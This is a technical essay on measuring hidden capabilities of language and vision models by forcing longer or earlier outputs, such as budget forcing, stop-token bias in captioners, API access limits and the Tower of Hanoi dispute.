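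exp(−d² / 2V) / √(2πV)

When the model's typical answer is far from the best one, spreading the answers out helps at first because more of them land near the best answer. With too much spread, fewer do. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share landing near the best answer peaks at V = d², where V is the variance of the answers and d is the distance from the typical answer to the best one.

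When the center of the model's answers stays at a distance d = 3 from the best answer and σᵣ² = 1, an answer variance of 1 gives an expected reward of 0.030. Raising the variance to 8 gives the maximum, 0.081, and raising it further to 48 gives 0.052. If the answers are already centered on the best answer (d = 0), raising the variance only lowers the expected reward.

The researchers tested the idea by sampling several answers from Qwen-1.5B after each "Wait", on GSM8K and MATH-500. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose slowly at first and then steeply, at about the point where accuracy fell. This supports the account but doesn't establish it. A model that has lost track of a long argument would also give varied answers, and the variation would then be a symptom of the failure. The curve is also only an analogy, because near misses earn no credit on mathematics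 problems.

They call the early gains a mirage, though users do benefit from a higher chance of a correct answer. For a test of hidden capability, their account implies that the model could already give the right answer and that ordinary sampling could have found it.

They tested that directly in their other experiment by dividing a budget of 16,000 tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. This gave up to 22% higher accuracy than spending the budget on one extended attempt. Evidently, the models could do much of what they were capable of at that budget without being forced to continue. The vote also helps because it discards answers that come up only once, which a single extended attempt can't do. Comparing the forced run with the average single attempt as well would show how much the vote contributes.

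### When training has shortened the thinking

Those three models are small and date from early 2025. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing can restore long thinking to a model that has lost it. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer. Developers usually cap the length of each attempt during such training to save computation, and an attempt that hits the cap without an answer gets no reward.

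The model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 percentage points higher on AIME than the original when both had 4,000 tokens at test time, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. At the 64,000-token limit, the original used about 27,300 tokens on average and the trained model only about 5,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the cap has become part of how the model behaves. The same reversal in scores appeared in all 18 of their main training runs, which covered three models and two caps for each.

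If the trained model had merely learned to stop early, forcing it to continue should have restored some of the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the end-of-thinking marker and the answer after it, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its score didn't change on AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

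They conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop. The forcing experiment by itself is weak evidence for that. On AIME, four rounds of "Wait" raised the trained model's token count from about 5,000 to fewer than 8,000, a length at which the original model also does poorly. The original solved 9.2% of the problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 34.2% with 16,000 and 78.8% with 64,000. The trained model never reached the lengths at which the original did best, so the experiment can't show what another 20,000 tokens would have done.

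A separate experiment shows how training could cause a model to stop early. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the original model on different sets of its own correct solutions, all with at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In the first set, the reasoning had ended naturally, while in the second, longer reasoning was cut off and an answer forced. With 64,000 tokens at test time, the first copy scored 4.3 points above the original model and the second scored 38.4 points below it. Both had trained on short examples, but only the second had learned to answer when it would normally have kept thinking.

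The drop in score also depends on the task. Training with a cap of 8,000 tokens shortened the model's average response on LiveCodeBench from about 38,300 tokens to 8,300, but its score with a 64,000-token limit fell by only 1.0 point. Much of the original model's extra thinking on those problems had added very little.

Thinking beyond the cap used in training can still improve a model's answers, if the training prepares the model for it. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest of the DeepSeek-R1 models in two ways, both with a budget of 24,000 tokens. In the ordinary version, the model reads all its earlier reasoning at every step. In their version, Delethink, it thinks in chunks of 8,000 tokens and starts each new chunk with little beyond the question and the last part of the previous chunk. Given more than 24,000 tokens at test time, the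 Delethink version kept improving, while the ordinary version did not.

Both versions started from the same model, so the plateau was not a fixed limit of that model. The difference may arise because a Delethink model never processes a longer text than it was trained on, however long it thinks. The benefit came from new training, so the result shows what the starting model could learn, but not that it already had a hidden capability.

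### Forcing an answer before the thinking ends

The opposite intervention is to stop the model's thinking early and force it to answer. An ordinary test gives zero to a model that runs out of tokens before answering, even if it had already found the correct answer and was still checking it. Forcing an answer distinguishes this case from one where the model had not found an answer.

Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the original Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning at 4,000 tokens, inserted the end-of-thinking marker and a phrase introducing the answer, and let the model continue briefly to finish.

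| Test | Responses cut off at 4,000 tokens | Gain from forcing an answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 100% | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.8% | 56.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 97.1% | 14.5 |

Guessing explains some of the correct answers in the middle row. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing blindly on every unfinished question would get a quarter of them right. Forcing produced a correct answer for 56.2/95.8, or about 59%, of the unfinished responses. If the model knew the answer to a share k of them and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.59, which makes k about 45%. Almost half the unfinished responses would then have reached a correct answer that the ordinary score missed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing adds almost nothing to the 8.9 points there.

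On AIME, the trained model led the original by 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens, but forcing the original to finish recovered only 8.9 of those points. Finishing on time therefore explains only part of the lead, and the trained model must also have got further in the same number of tokens. This is better evidence for compressed reasoning than the test with "Wait".

Compressing the model itself can also keep it from finishing. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) stored the weights of Qwen3-1.7B in about two bits each instead of 16 and tested several versions on MATH-500. They counted an answer only if the model had ended its reasoning within 32,000 tokens. The responses divide as follows, based on their figures.

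| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Finished and correct | Finished and wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 91.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Compressed, with scale factors retuned | 47.5% | 40.5% | 12.0% |
| The same, with further training | 43.0% | 26.6% | 30.4% |
| Compressed by training alone | 32.1% | 23.3% | 44.6% |

The share of unfinished problems sets an upper limit on how much forcing an answer could add. In the second row, the score would reach only 59.5% even if every unfinished problem were answered correctly, so most of the loss there comes from wrong reasoning. In the last row, the score could reach 76.7%, so an evaluator who looked only at the 32.1% could badly misjudge the model. These limits are generous, because unfinished problems are probably harder than average and some of the traces are loops that never reach an answer. Sukthanker and Cameron report that budget forcing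 narrowed the gap in finishing rates but didn't close it. In compressed versions of the 14-billion-parameter model, about 97% of the traces finished, so forcing could recover little.

### When the model keeps reasoning anyway

A forced answer measures what the model could do at the cut only if its reasoning ends there. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the ‹/think› marker partway through the reasoning of four models and looked for a second marker later in the text, a sign that the reasoning had continued. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B produced a second marker in 16% to 34% of responses on average, depending on the method used to choose the cut. The other two models did so in less than 3%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since one of those two, Qwen3-14B, is as large as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

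The text between the two markers looked like more thinking. On AIME, the affected responses of the 14B DeepSeek model had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" between the markers, compared with 463 tokens and no uses of "Wait" after the second. The more reasoning the cut removed, the more tended to reappear in the answer. When the model ended its own thinking, no second marker followed.

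Koh and colleagues then strengthened the marker's influence by adding a constant to later tokens' attention to it. Most of the affected responses now stopped reasoning after the cut. Across five tests, the DeepSeek model's correct answers on the 178 affected problems fell from 155 to 135, while its accuracy on the other problems rose slightly. The simplest reading is that the model had needed the reasoning after the cut to reach about 20 of its correct answers.

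Forced-answer scores can therefore overstate what a model already knew. Tightly limiting answer length, as in the test by Zavidnyi and colleagues, reduces the problem because it leaves little room for new reasoning. An evaluator can also search for answers that contain a second marker and report them separately.

### Reading the answer during the thinking

An evaluator can insert the marker at many points, record the answer each time, then delete the insertion and let the original reasoning continue. Koh and colleagues chose where to cut the reasoning with two such methods, both designed to save tokens. DEER has the model write a trial answer when its reasoning reaches a "Wait", and ends the thinking if the probability of that answer is high enough. DynaSoR prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and ends the thinking once the answers agree.

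Both methods track whether the model has settled on an answer, which may be the wrong one. With a reference answer, an evaluator could use teacher forcing to read the probability of the correct answer at each point:

P(correct answer | question, first t tokens of thinking, marker)

Suppose an evaluator reads this probability around a forced "Wait" and gets one of three patterns.

| Before "Wait" | Directly after "Wait" | 1,000 tokens later | Likely explanation |
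|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | The answer was already available |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.37 | The cue word shifted the answer |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | The model worked the answer out afterwards |

In the second pattern, one added token is too little text for a new argument, so the change must come mainly from the word itself. The third pattern doesn't show whether the model needed the content of the new reasoning or just the computation. Replacing the 1,000 tokens with filler would help distinguish the two, because it would remove the content but keep the computation. The third pattern could also come from one lucky sample of reasoning, so the evaluator should continue from the same "Wait" many times and average the final probabilities.

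A low probability for the right answer before "Wait" also needs careful interpretation, because it reflects only one line of reasoning. A model that has just reasoned its way to a wrong answer will give the right one a low probability even if it solves the problem in half its other attempts, which only new attempts starting from the question can show. The probability can also be low because the model ignores the inserted marker and favors more reasoning. Supplying an opening such as "The answer is" reduces this problem, as it does in multiple-choice tests.

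## Can knowledge stay hidden when an image captioner is made to write more?

Image captioners, which describe pictures in words, are well suited to tests of hidden capability because annotators have already listed what many pictures contain, so an evaluator can count what a caption leaves out. A common benchmark, CHAIR, checks captions of photographs from the COCO collection against a list of 80 object categories, such as dogs and trucks. Recall is the share of the categories in a picture that the caption names. The false-object rate is the share of object mentions that refer to something not in the picture.

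Two studies made image captioners write more and got different results. In one, the longer captions added many correct details. In the other, the extra text mostly repeated the original captions, although there is some evidence that the models had knowledge that the longer captions still left out.

### Captioners that learned to stop after ten words

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, studied two versions of BLIP-2, built on the language models OPT and T5, and a third captioner, PaliGemma. All three had learned from short COCO captions and wrote only about ten words per picture. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva blamed a bias towards the stop token, which ends every training caption, and removed it with further training. The model wrote a caption for a COCO photograph, and the training then lowered the probability of the stop token at the end:

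loss = log P(stop | picture, caption so far)

The training used no reference captions and no reward for correct details. It changed only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model and ended when captions reached 60 tokens. For comparison, the researchers blocked the stop token in the original models.

The table shows the results on DCI, a set of 7,805 pictures with detailed descriptions. The detail score measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match those in the reference. A GPT-4 model rated coherence from 1 to 5.

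| Model | Version | Words | Detail score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | Original | 12.0 | 35.4 | 3.10 |
| | Stop token blocked | 41.6 | 43.5 | 2.14 |
| | Trained to stop later | 34.0 | 44.2 | 2.41 |
| BLIP-2 T5 | Original | 10.1 | 34.6 | 3.03 |
| | Stop token blocked | 31.1 | 40.9 | 2.17 |
| | Trained to stop later | 39.0 | 46.5 | 3.51 |
| PaliGemma | Original | 10.3 | 35.0 | 3.42 |
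| | Stop token blocked | 33.7 | 40.7 | 2.02 |
| | Trained to stop later | 22.8 | 43.8 | 3.41 |

The new training gave the models no information about what the pictures contained, so the extra detail is good evidence of a hidden capability. The details were also specific to each picture. A search system using PaliGemma's captions picked the right scene out of 1,000 city scenes 26.6% of the time before the training and 58.6% after. TinyLLaVA, a model of similar size trained to write detailed captions, scored 53.2 for detail on DCI. Training the three models to stop later closed between half and two-thirds of their gap to that score.

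Blocking the stop token also raised the detail score but made the text much less coherent. For a photograph of two children in front of a Christmas tree, PaliGemma with its stop token blocked described the children three times, the last time in capitals, and left out the tree. After the training, it mentioned the tree and added a house with lights. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva observe that captions produced by blocking the stop token read like several short, generic captions strung together, whereas the trained models worked the extra details into the whole caption.

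For BLIP-2 OPT, the advantage of training over blocking depends on the decoding method. The table uses beam search. With contrastive decoding, which discourages repetition, blocking gave a detail score of 45.8 on DCI, higher than the trained model's 44.2. (The paper's comparison of decoding methods lists 46.47 for the trained model, but that is the score of BLIP-2 T5.) Blocking could therefore produce most of this model's gain without training, although the captions were still slightly less coherent than the trained model's.

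The longer captions had higher recall but also more errors. On COCO, BLIP-2 OPT's recall rose from 48.6% to 60.8%, and its false-object rate rose from 2.5% to 6.2%. For BLIP-2 T5, recall rose from 43.8% to 60.8% and the false-object rate from 2.4% to 7.3%. For PaliGemma, recall rose from 54.9% to 57.9% and the false-object rate from 3.8% to 4.3%. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva note that the false-object rates are probably too high, because a real object counts as false if the short reference captions don't mention it.

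### Fewer errors from naming fewer objects

Other captioners write too much. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) studied LLaVA-1.5, which had learned from long, detailed captions. They found that its probability of stopping at the end of a sentence depended on how much of the picture the text had covered. Blurring the picture with noise raised this probability, while adding a second picture or hiding part of the caption lowered it. They then changed the training so that long reference captions no longer taught the model to avoid stopping. The false-object rate fell from 15.4% to 11.3%, but recall also fell, from 77.1% to 74.3%.

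Methods that adjust a model's outputs without further training often involve the same trade-off between errors and recall. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on three models in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* For LLaVA-NeXT, recall and the share of captions with a false object had a positive correlation of 0.73, and only two of the six methods reduced errors without lowering recall. A lower error rate can therefore mean that a model names fewer objects rather than recognizes them better.

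Lee tested whether this also applies to preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favor the better one. The study covers four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained this way to reduce false objects. The table shows results for 500 COCO photographs.

| Model | False-object rate | Recall | Words | Categories named per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
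| Base model | 14.4% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four versions made fewer errors but also named fewer of the objects in the pictures. None of them improved significantly on a combined score for precision and recall. RLAIF-V wrote longer captions than the base model but named one fewer category on average, so caption length doesn't explain why it named fewer.

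To find out how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects, Lee added a positive bias to the base model's stop token until its recall matched that of each trained version. A single greedy run gives the results for every such bias, as described earlier. If H is the false-object rate, the share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces is

s = [H(base) − H(base stopped early)] / [H(base) − H(trained version)]

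The base model's rate was 11.0 points higher than RLAIF-V's before recall was equalized and 4.3 points higher at equal recall, so early stopping reproduced 6.7 points of the gap, or 61%. The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage at equal recall.

This doesn't mean the training taught these models to stop early. The base model reached RLAIF-V's recall in about 52 words, while RLAIF-V used 93. When Lee instead matched the base model to each trained version by word count, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the improvement. Lee makes no claim about how the training reduced errors.

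### Longer captions with few new objects

If stopping early caused the loss of recall, delaying the stop should restore it. Lee added a bias of up to −10 to the stop token of each trained version, and counted the gain only while fewer than 5% of captions reached the 512-token limit. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered 2%, 9% and 4% of the recall they had lost on COCO. On AMBER, a second benchmark, they recovered 17%, 24% and 8%. HA-DPO had lost only 4.5 points of recall on COCO and recovered 58% of that loss.

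Nearly all the added object mentions repeated categories already in the captions. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words and gained 989 object mentions, of which 38 named a new category. CSR's grew from 75 to 90 words and gained 529 object mentions, of which 19 named a new category.

RLAIF-V's captions grew only from 93 to 98 words, so its result is weak evidence about what much longer captions would contain. Even a bias of −10 does not fully mask the stop token, so captions still ended wherever that token was more than about 22,000 times as probable as the best alternative. The test of CHAIR-DPO was harder, because at the biases that brought its recall closest to the base model's, most of its captions ran to the token limit. Its recall was still 11.3 points lower than the base model's.

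The base model's captions for the same pictures named 47% to 48% of the object categories that each of the three versions had missed. The three versions' own captions with a bias of −10 named 2%, 13% and 2% of them. On AMBER, the base captions named only 15% to 18% of the missed objects.

Some of these correct answers may be guesses. On the second set of photographs, only 38.5% to 41.8% of the categories named in the base model's caption but not in the trained version's were in the picture. The base model did use the picture, though. The probabilities it gave these words separated correct categories from false ones better than chance, and this separation almost disappeared when Lee substituted a different picture.

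Lee used those probabilities to add the base model's more confident categories to the trained versions' captions. This brought recall on the second set to within one point of the base model's. Fewer of the distinct objects named in the expanded captions were false than in the base model's own captions, but more than half of the added categories were wrong. The result shows the base model had useful information about the missing objects, but training could have erased that information from the trained versions.

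### What the token probabilities suggest

Lee also used teacher forcing, which can test the trained versions more directly. Each model read the base model's captions, and Lee recorded the probability it gave to the first token of every object word. The change from the base model is

d = log P(word | trained version) − log P(word | base model)

with the same picture and preceding text for both. The captions contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of false ones. The table compares the average changes with the results on longer captions. The changes are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a change of −1 means that the probability fell to about 37% of its earlier value.

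| Model | Recall lost (points) | Share recovered by writing more | Average change on real objects | Average change on false objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 12.3 | 2% | −2.70 | −6.92 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 15.2 | 9% | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| CSR | 14.7 | 4% | +0.05 | −0.27 |

For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the two methods seem to give conflicting results. Both models recovered little of their lost recall when made to write longer captions, but when given the base model's captions as context, they assigned real objects almost the same probability as the base model did. This suggests that both models kept knowledge that forced continuation failed to bring out. Training may have changed the probability of phrases that introduce a new object, such as "There is also", more than that of the object words that follow. Lee's test supplied those phrases, but a model writing its own caption has to produce them.

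That is an inference from Lee's figures, not Lee's own conclusion. Its main weakness is that the averages include objects that both captions name, as well as repeated mentions, which are easy to predict once the text has named an object. Suppose a tenth of the real mentions are of objects that CHAIR-DPO leaves out of its captions. If the other mentions didn't change, an overall average of −0.03 would mean a change of only −0.3 on the omitted objects. But if the others rose by 0.1, the omitted ones must have fallen by 1.2, to about 30% of their earlier probability.

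A better test would average the probabilities only at the first mentions of real objects that the trained version omits. An evaluator could also add "There is also a" to the trained version's own caption and read the probability of each missing object. This would remove any help from the base model's text. Repeating both tests with the wrong picture would show whether the probabilities depend on the picture.

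RLAIF-V's probability for real objects fell to about a fifteenth of its earlier value, but its probability for false objects fell much further. The two changes differed by 4.21 nats with the right picture and only 0.85 with a different one. RLAIF-V had become less likely to name any object in these captions, but it used the picture to tell real objects from false ones. Its low probabilities are therefore weak evidence that it can't recognize the objects it omits.

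The base model also leaves out objects it has registered internally. Before LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a caption, *PatchGate* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applied the model's output layer to its internal representation of each part of the picture to score every object word. Among objects the caption didn't mention, a visible one scored higher than an absent one 89% of the time. Ko and colleagues then raised the logits of well-supported words the model had not yet written and lowered those of poorly supported ones. Coverage of visible objects on AMBER rose from 49.4% to 56.0%, and the false-object rate fell from 7.5% to 6.6%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, coverage rose only from 58.8% to 60.2%. The paper didn't test the preference-trained versions, but the same method could show whether those models still register the objects they omit.

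### Asking about each object directly

An evaluator can also ask whether a particular object is in the picture. Lee did this with POPE, a set of 9,000 yes/no questions. RLAIF-V scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the base model across POPE's three parts. It also answered yes less often, to 33.5% of the questions in one part compared with 40.6% for the base model, so its lower scores may not reflect a loss of knowledge.

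For each trained version, Lee corrected for this by adding a constant to the base model's log-odds of yes against no, so that both models answered yes equally often. The base model's accuracy was then within 0.8 points of the trained version's in every part, and the two models gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. Most of the change in accuracy therefore came from a shift in the models' tendency to answer yes.

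On POPE, CHAIR-DPO scored at most 0.7 points below the base model, and CSR scored about the same. That fits with both having kept their knowledge of objects, but POPE is a weak test of what a model sees. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy by only about 3%. The questions also weren't limited to objects the captions had missed.

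### Why the two studies differ

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva's captioners stopped after about ten words, before describing much of the picture. Lee's wrote at least 75 words and still left objects out, so the stop token probably didn't cause the omissions. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also trained their captioners, while Lee changed only the stop token's logit during greedy decoding, which can't alter the earlier part of a caption. Applying Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva's training to CHAIR-DPO or CSR would show whether rewriting the whole caption adds the missing objects.

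Lee's results come from versions of one older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding and a single prompt that asked for a detailed description. Sampling many captions or asking the model to list everything it can see might bring out objects that the greedy caption omits. Delaying the stop token failed to recover most of the missing objects, but until someone tries these other methods, we can't conclude that the models were unable to name them.

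## What can be tested when stop tokens and probabilities are out of reach?

Lee could delay the stop token because anyone can download LLaVA-1.5. With an open-weight model, a tester can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary, mask any of them and begin the reply with any text. The companies that sell the most capable models run them on their own servers, so a tester has only the access the interface provides. The newest models' interfaces provide less access than their predecessors' did.

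### What the latest models allow

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't return log-probabilities or accept a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide, as it stood in November 2026, allows requests for log-probabilities across the GPT-6 family only when reasoning is off. Testers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide describes no setting for blocking the stop token or writing the start of the model's reply.

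Users have tested how many alternative tokens the previous generation returned with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got log-probabilities for up to five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error. Another user later successfully requested 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

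Even a list of 20 alternatives might not include the stop token. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* alleges that OpenAI calculates the returned values separately, in a way that hides special tokens. This is unconfirmed, but a tester can check for it by comparing the returned values with how often runs stop. In the planets example, removing the stop token and rescaling the rest would raise the comma's value after "Mars" from 0.08 to 0.80, even though most runs would still end there.

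Anthropic's API returns no token probabilities, but for years it let testers write the first words of the reply, a technique called prefill. According to Anthropic in 2025, the model continued from the end of the supplied text if extended thinking was off. A tester could supply "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars," including the final comma, and see whether the model continued with "Jupiter".

Prefill works on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models but returns an error on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* as it stood in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that prefill can also fail on Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, and that Sonnet 4.5 retires on 30 November. Sonnet 5.5 omits its thinking text by default and shows at most a summary, so a tester can't block the end-of-thinking marker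 and insert "Wait", as in budget forcing.

Google added log-probabilities later than OpenAI. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on 16 July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. They cover the chosen token and its top alternatives, and *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, by the developer rodrigomalara, gives the permitted number of alternatives as 1 to 20. Support for later models is doubtful. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports that 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no values, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another user found that the settings were missing from Google's newer Interactions API.

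Without log-probabilities, a tester can still estimate some stop probabilities by counting. If 100 runs reach "Mars" and 90 of them end there, the stop probability is about 0.90, with a standard error of 0.03. If all 100 end there, the true value could be 0.97 or 0.9999, so the tester can't tell from the count how close the model came to continuing. With a reasoning model, the count also averages over different reasoning texts that the tester can't see.

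The interface usually reports why an output ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, `end_turn` means the model finished by itself, `max_tokens` means the output reached the tester's limit, and `refusal` means the model declined, which safety classifiers can trigger. A tester who doesn't record this value could think the model stopped by itself when a length limit or a classifier stopped it.

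### Substitutes for masking

The simplest substitute is to ask the model for more. This isn't equivalent to masking, because the next token depends on different text:

masking: P(next token | task, answer so far, no stop)

new message: P(next token | task, answer so far, end of turn, "Please continue")

When the stop token is masked, the model is still in the middle of its answer. The new message instead comes after a finished answer and asks for more, which implies that something is missing. If a model that listed four planets now adds the other four correctly, it was evidently able to list them from the start. But the same message might lead it to add Pluto to a complete list. Sending the message after complete answers as well shows how often it leads to unnecessary additions.

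Sending the model its finished answer without a new message usually achieves nothing. Anthropic warns that a model will stay finished once it has judged its turn complete, and recommends "Please continue" in a new user message as a last resort against empty replies. For continuations that once relied on prefill, Anthropic suggests quoting the earlier text in a user message and telling the model that its response was interrupted. If the model ended the answer itself, the claim of an interruption is false, and it is a stronger hint than "Please continue". This method also lets the tester quote text that the model never wrote, which makes it the nearest remaining substitute for prefill.

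A tester can raise the output limit without changing the prompt, but this helps only if the output stopped because it reached the limit. If the stop reason is `end_turn`, the model ended the output itself, and a higher limit won't help. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the limit covers both thinking and the answer, so the model can use up a small limit before it writes any of the answer.

Splitting a task into parts, as Bai and colleagues did to get longer texts from GPT-4o, changes more. Each part has its own instructions, and the tester or a program tracks what remains, so the model doesn't have to organize the whole task.

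When the expected output is long and regular, a tester can ask the model for a program that prints it. A model that stops after 50 of 1,000 lines may write a correct ten-line program, which shows that it knows the rule. But the computer carries out the steps, so the program can't show whether the model could have done so itself. A public dispute in 2025 centered on this distinction between knowing a rule and carrying it out.

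### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple, tested reasoning models on four types of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top. The number of moves is therefore

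M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

which makes 31 moves for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. The models had to write out every move.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved five disks almost every time, but its accuracy fell to about zero by ten. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles got harder, then reasoned less near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on how far the models' reasoning could scale. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

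*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Lawsen with the model Claude Opus listed as co-author, argued that the output format caused the failures. It cited a model that wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. An automatic grader counts such an answer as a failure of reasoning. When asked instead to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did well in a small number of trials, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The reply also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, so a model would be right to give up on them.

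Whether output length explains the Tower of Hanoi failures depends on how many tokens the list of moves needs. A plain list grows in proportion to the number of moves, and the table assumes ten tokens per move. The reply's estimate instead grew with the square of the number of moves, which put the limit at seven or eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if the model also writes the list in its reasoning |
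|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000 tokens in these tests, too few to write out the list for 15 disks, so its failure there is not evidence about its reasoning. Ten disks would have fitted even if it had written the list twice. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus (2025) accepted that some puzzles were too long but noted that eight disks were well within the limit. The 15-disk list is still too long for a single output from a current model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, enough for 13 disks at this rate if the reasoning is short.

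Counting tokens shows whether a full answer would fit within the limit, but a model can also stop well below it. An evaluator can therefore sort the failed outputs into three groups: those the limit cut off after only correct moves, those the model ended itself after only correct moves, and those with a wrong move. Early stopping can't explain the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error with ten disks often came at around move 100, so at least part of the collapse came from errors in carrying out the procedure.

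In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzles and asked for the solution in small steps, so that no single output had to be long. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. The researchers concluded that output limits had contributed to the original failures but didn't fully explain them. The original result on the river puzzles did not hold once they removed the unsolvable cases, and models solved instances with more than 100 pairs.

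The shrinking reasoning is still harder to interpret. A model may have ended its thinking because it lost track, or because it judged a list of a thousand moves not worth writing. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the original study, has public weights, so anyone can test this by masking its end-of-thinking marker. Outside testers could only change the prompt or the budget for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

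### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. The longest task it completes with a success rate of s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,931. To solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi half the time, it needs 99.93% accuracy per move. Small differences in per-step accuracy can therefore make a capability seem to appear suddenly or to be absent.

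Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) started from this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave the models the plan and the knowledge that the task required. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn it got one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

Larger models kept the total correct for far more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the formula above doesn't account for. The Tower of Hanoi results suggest the same. At one error per 100 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 73% of the time. It was nearly perfect on that puzzle, so it must have been less accurate per move on the longer one.

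To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at a later turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history was entirely correct, which they attribute to the history's length. It fell further as they added errors. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the text contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. In a single turn, GPT-5 could process more than 1,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 could process 432. Both models date from 2025, so these figures are too old to set a limit for current models.

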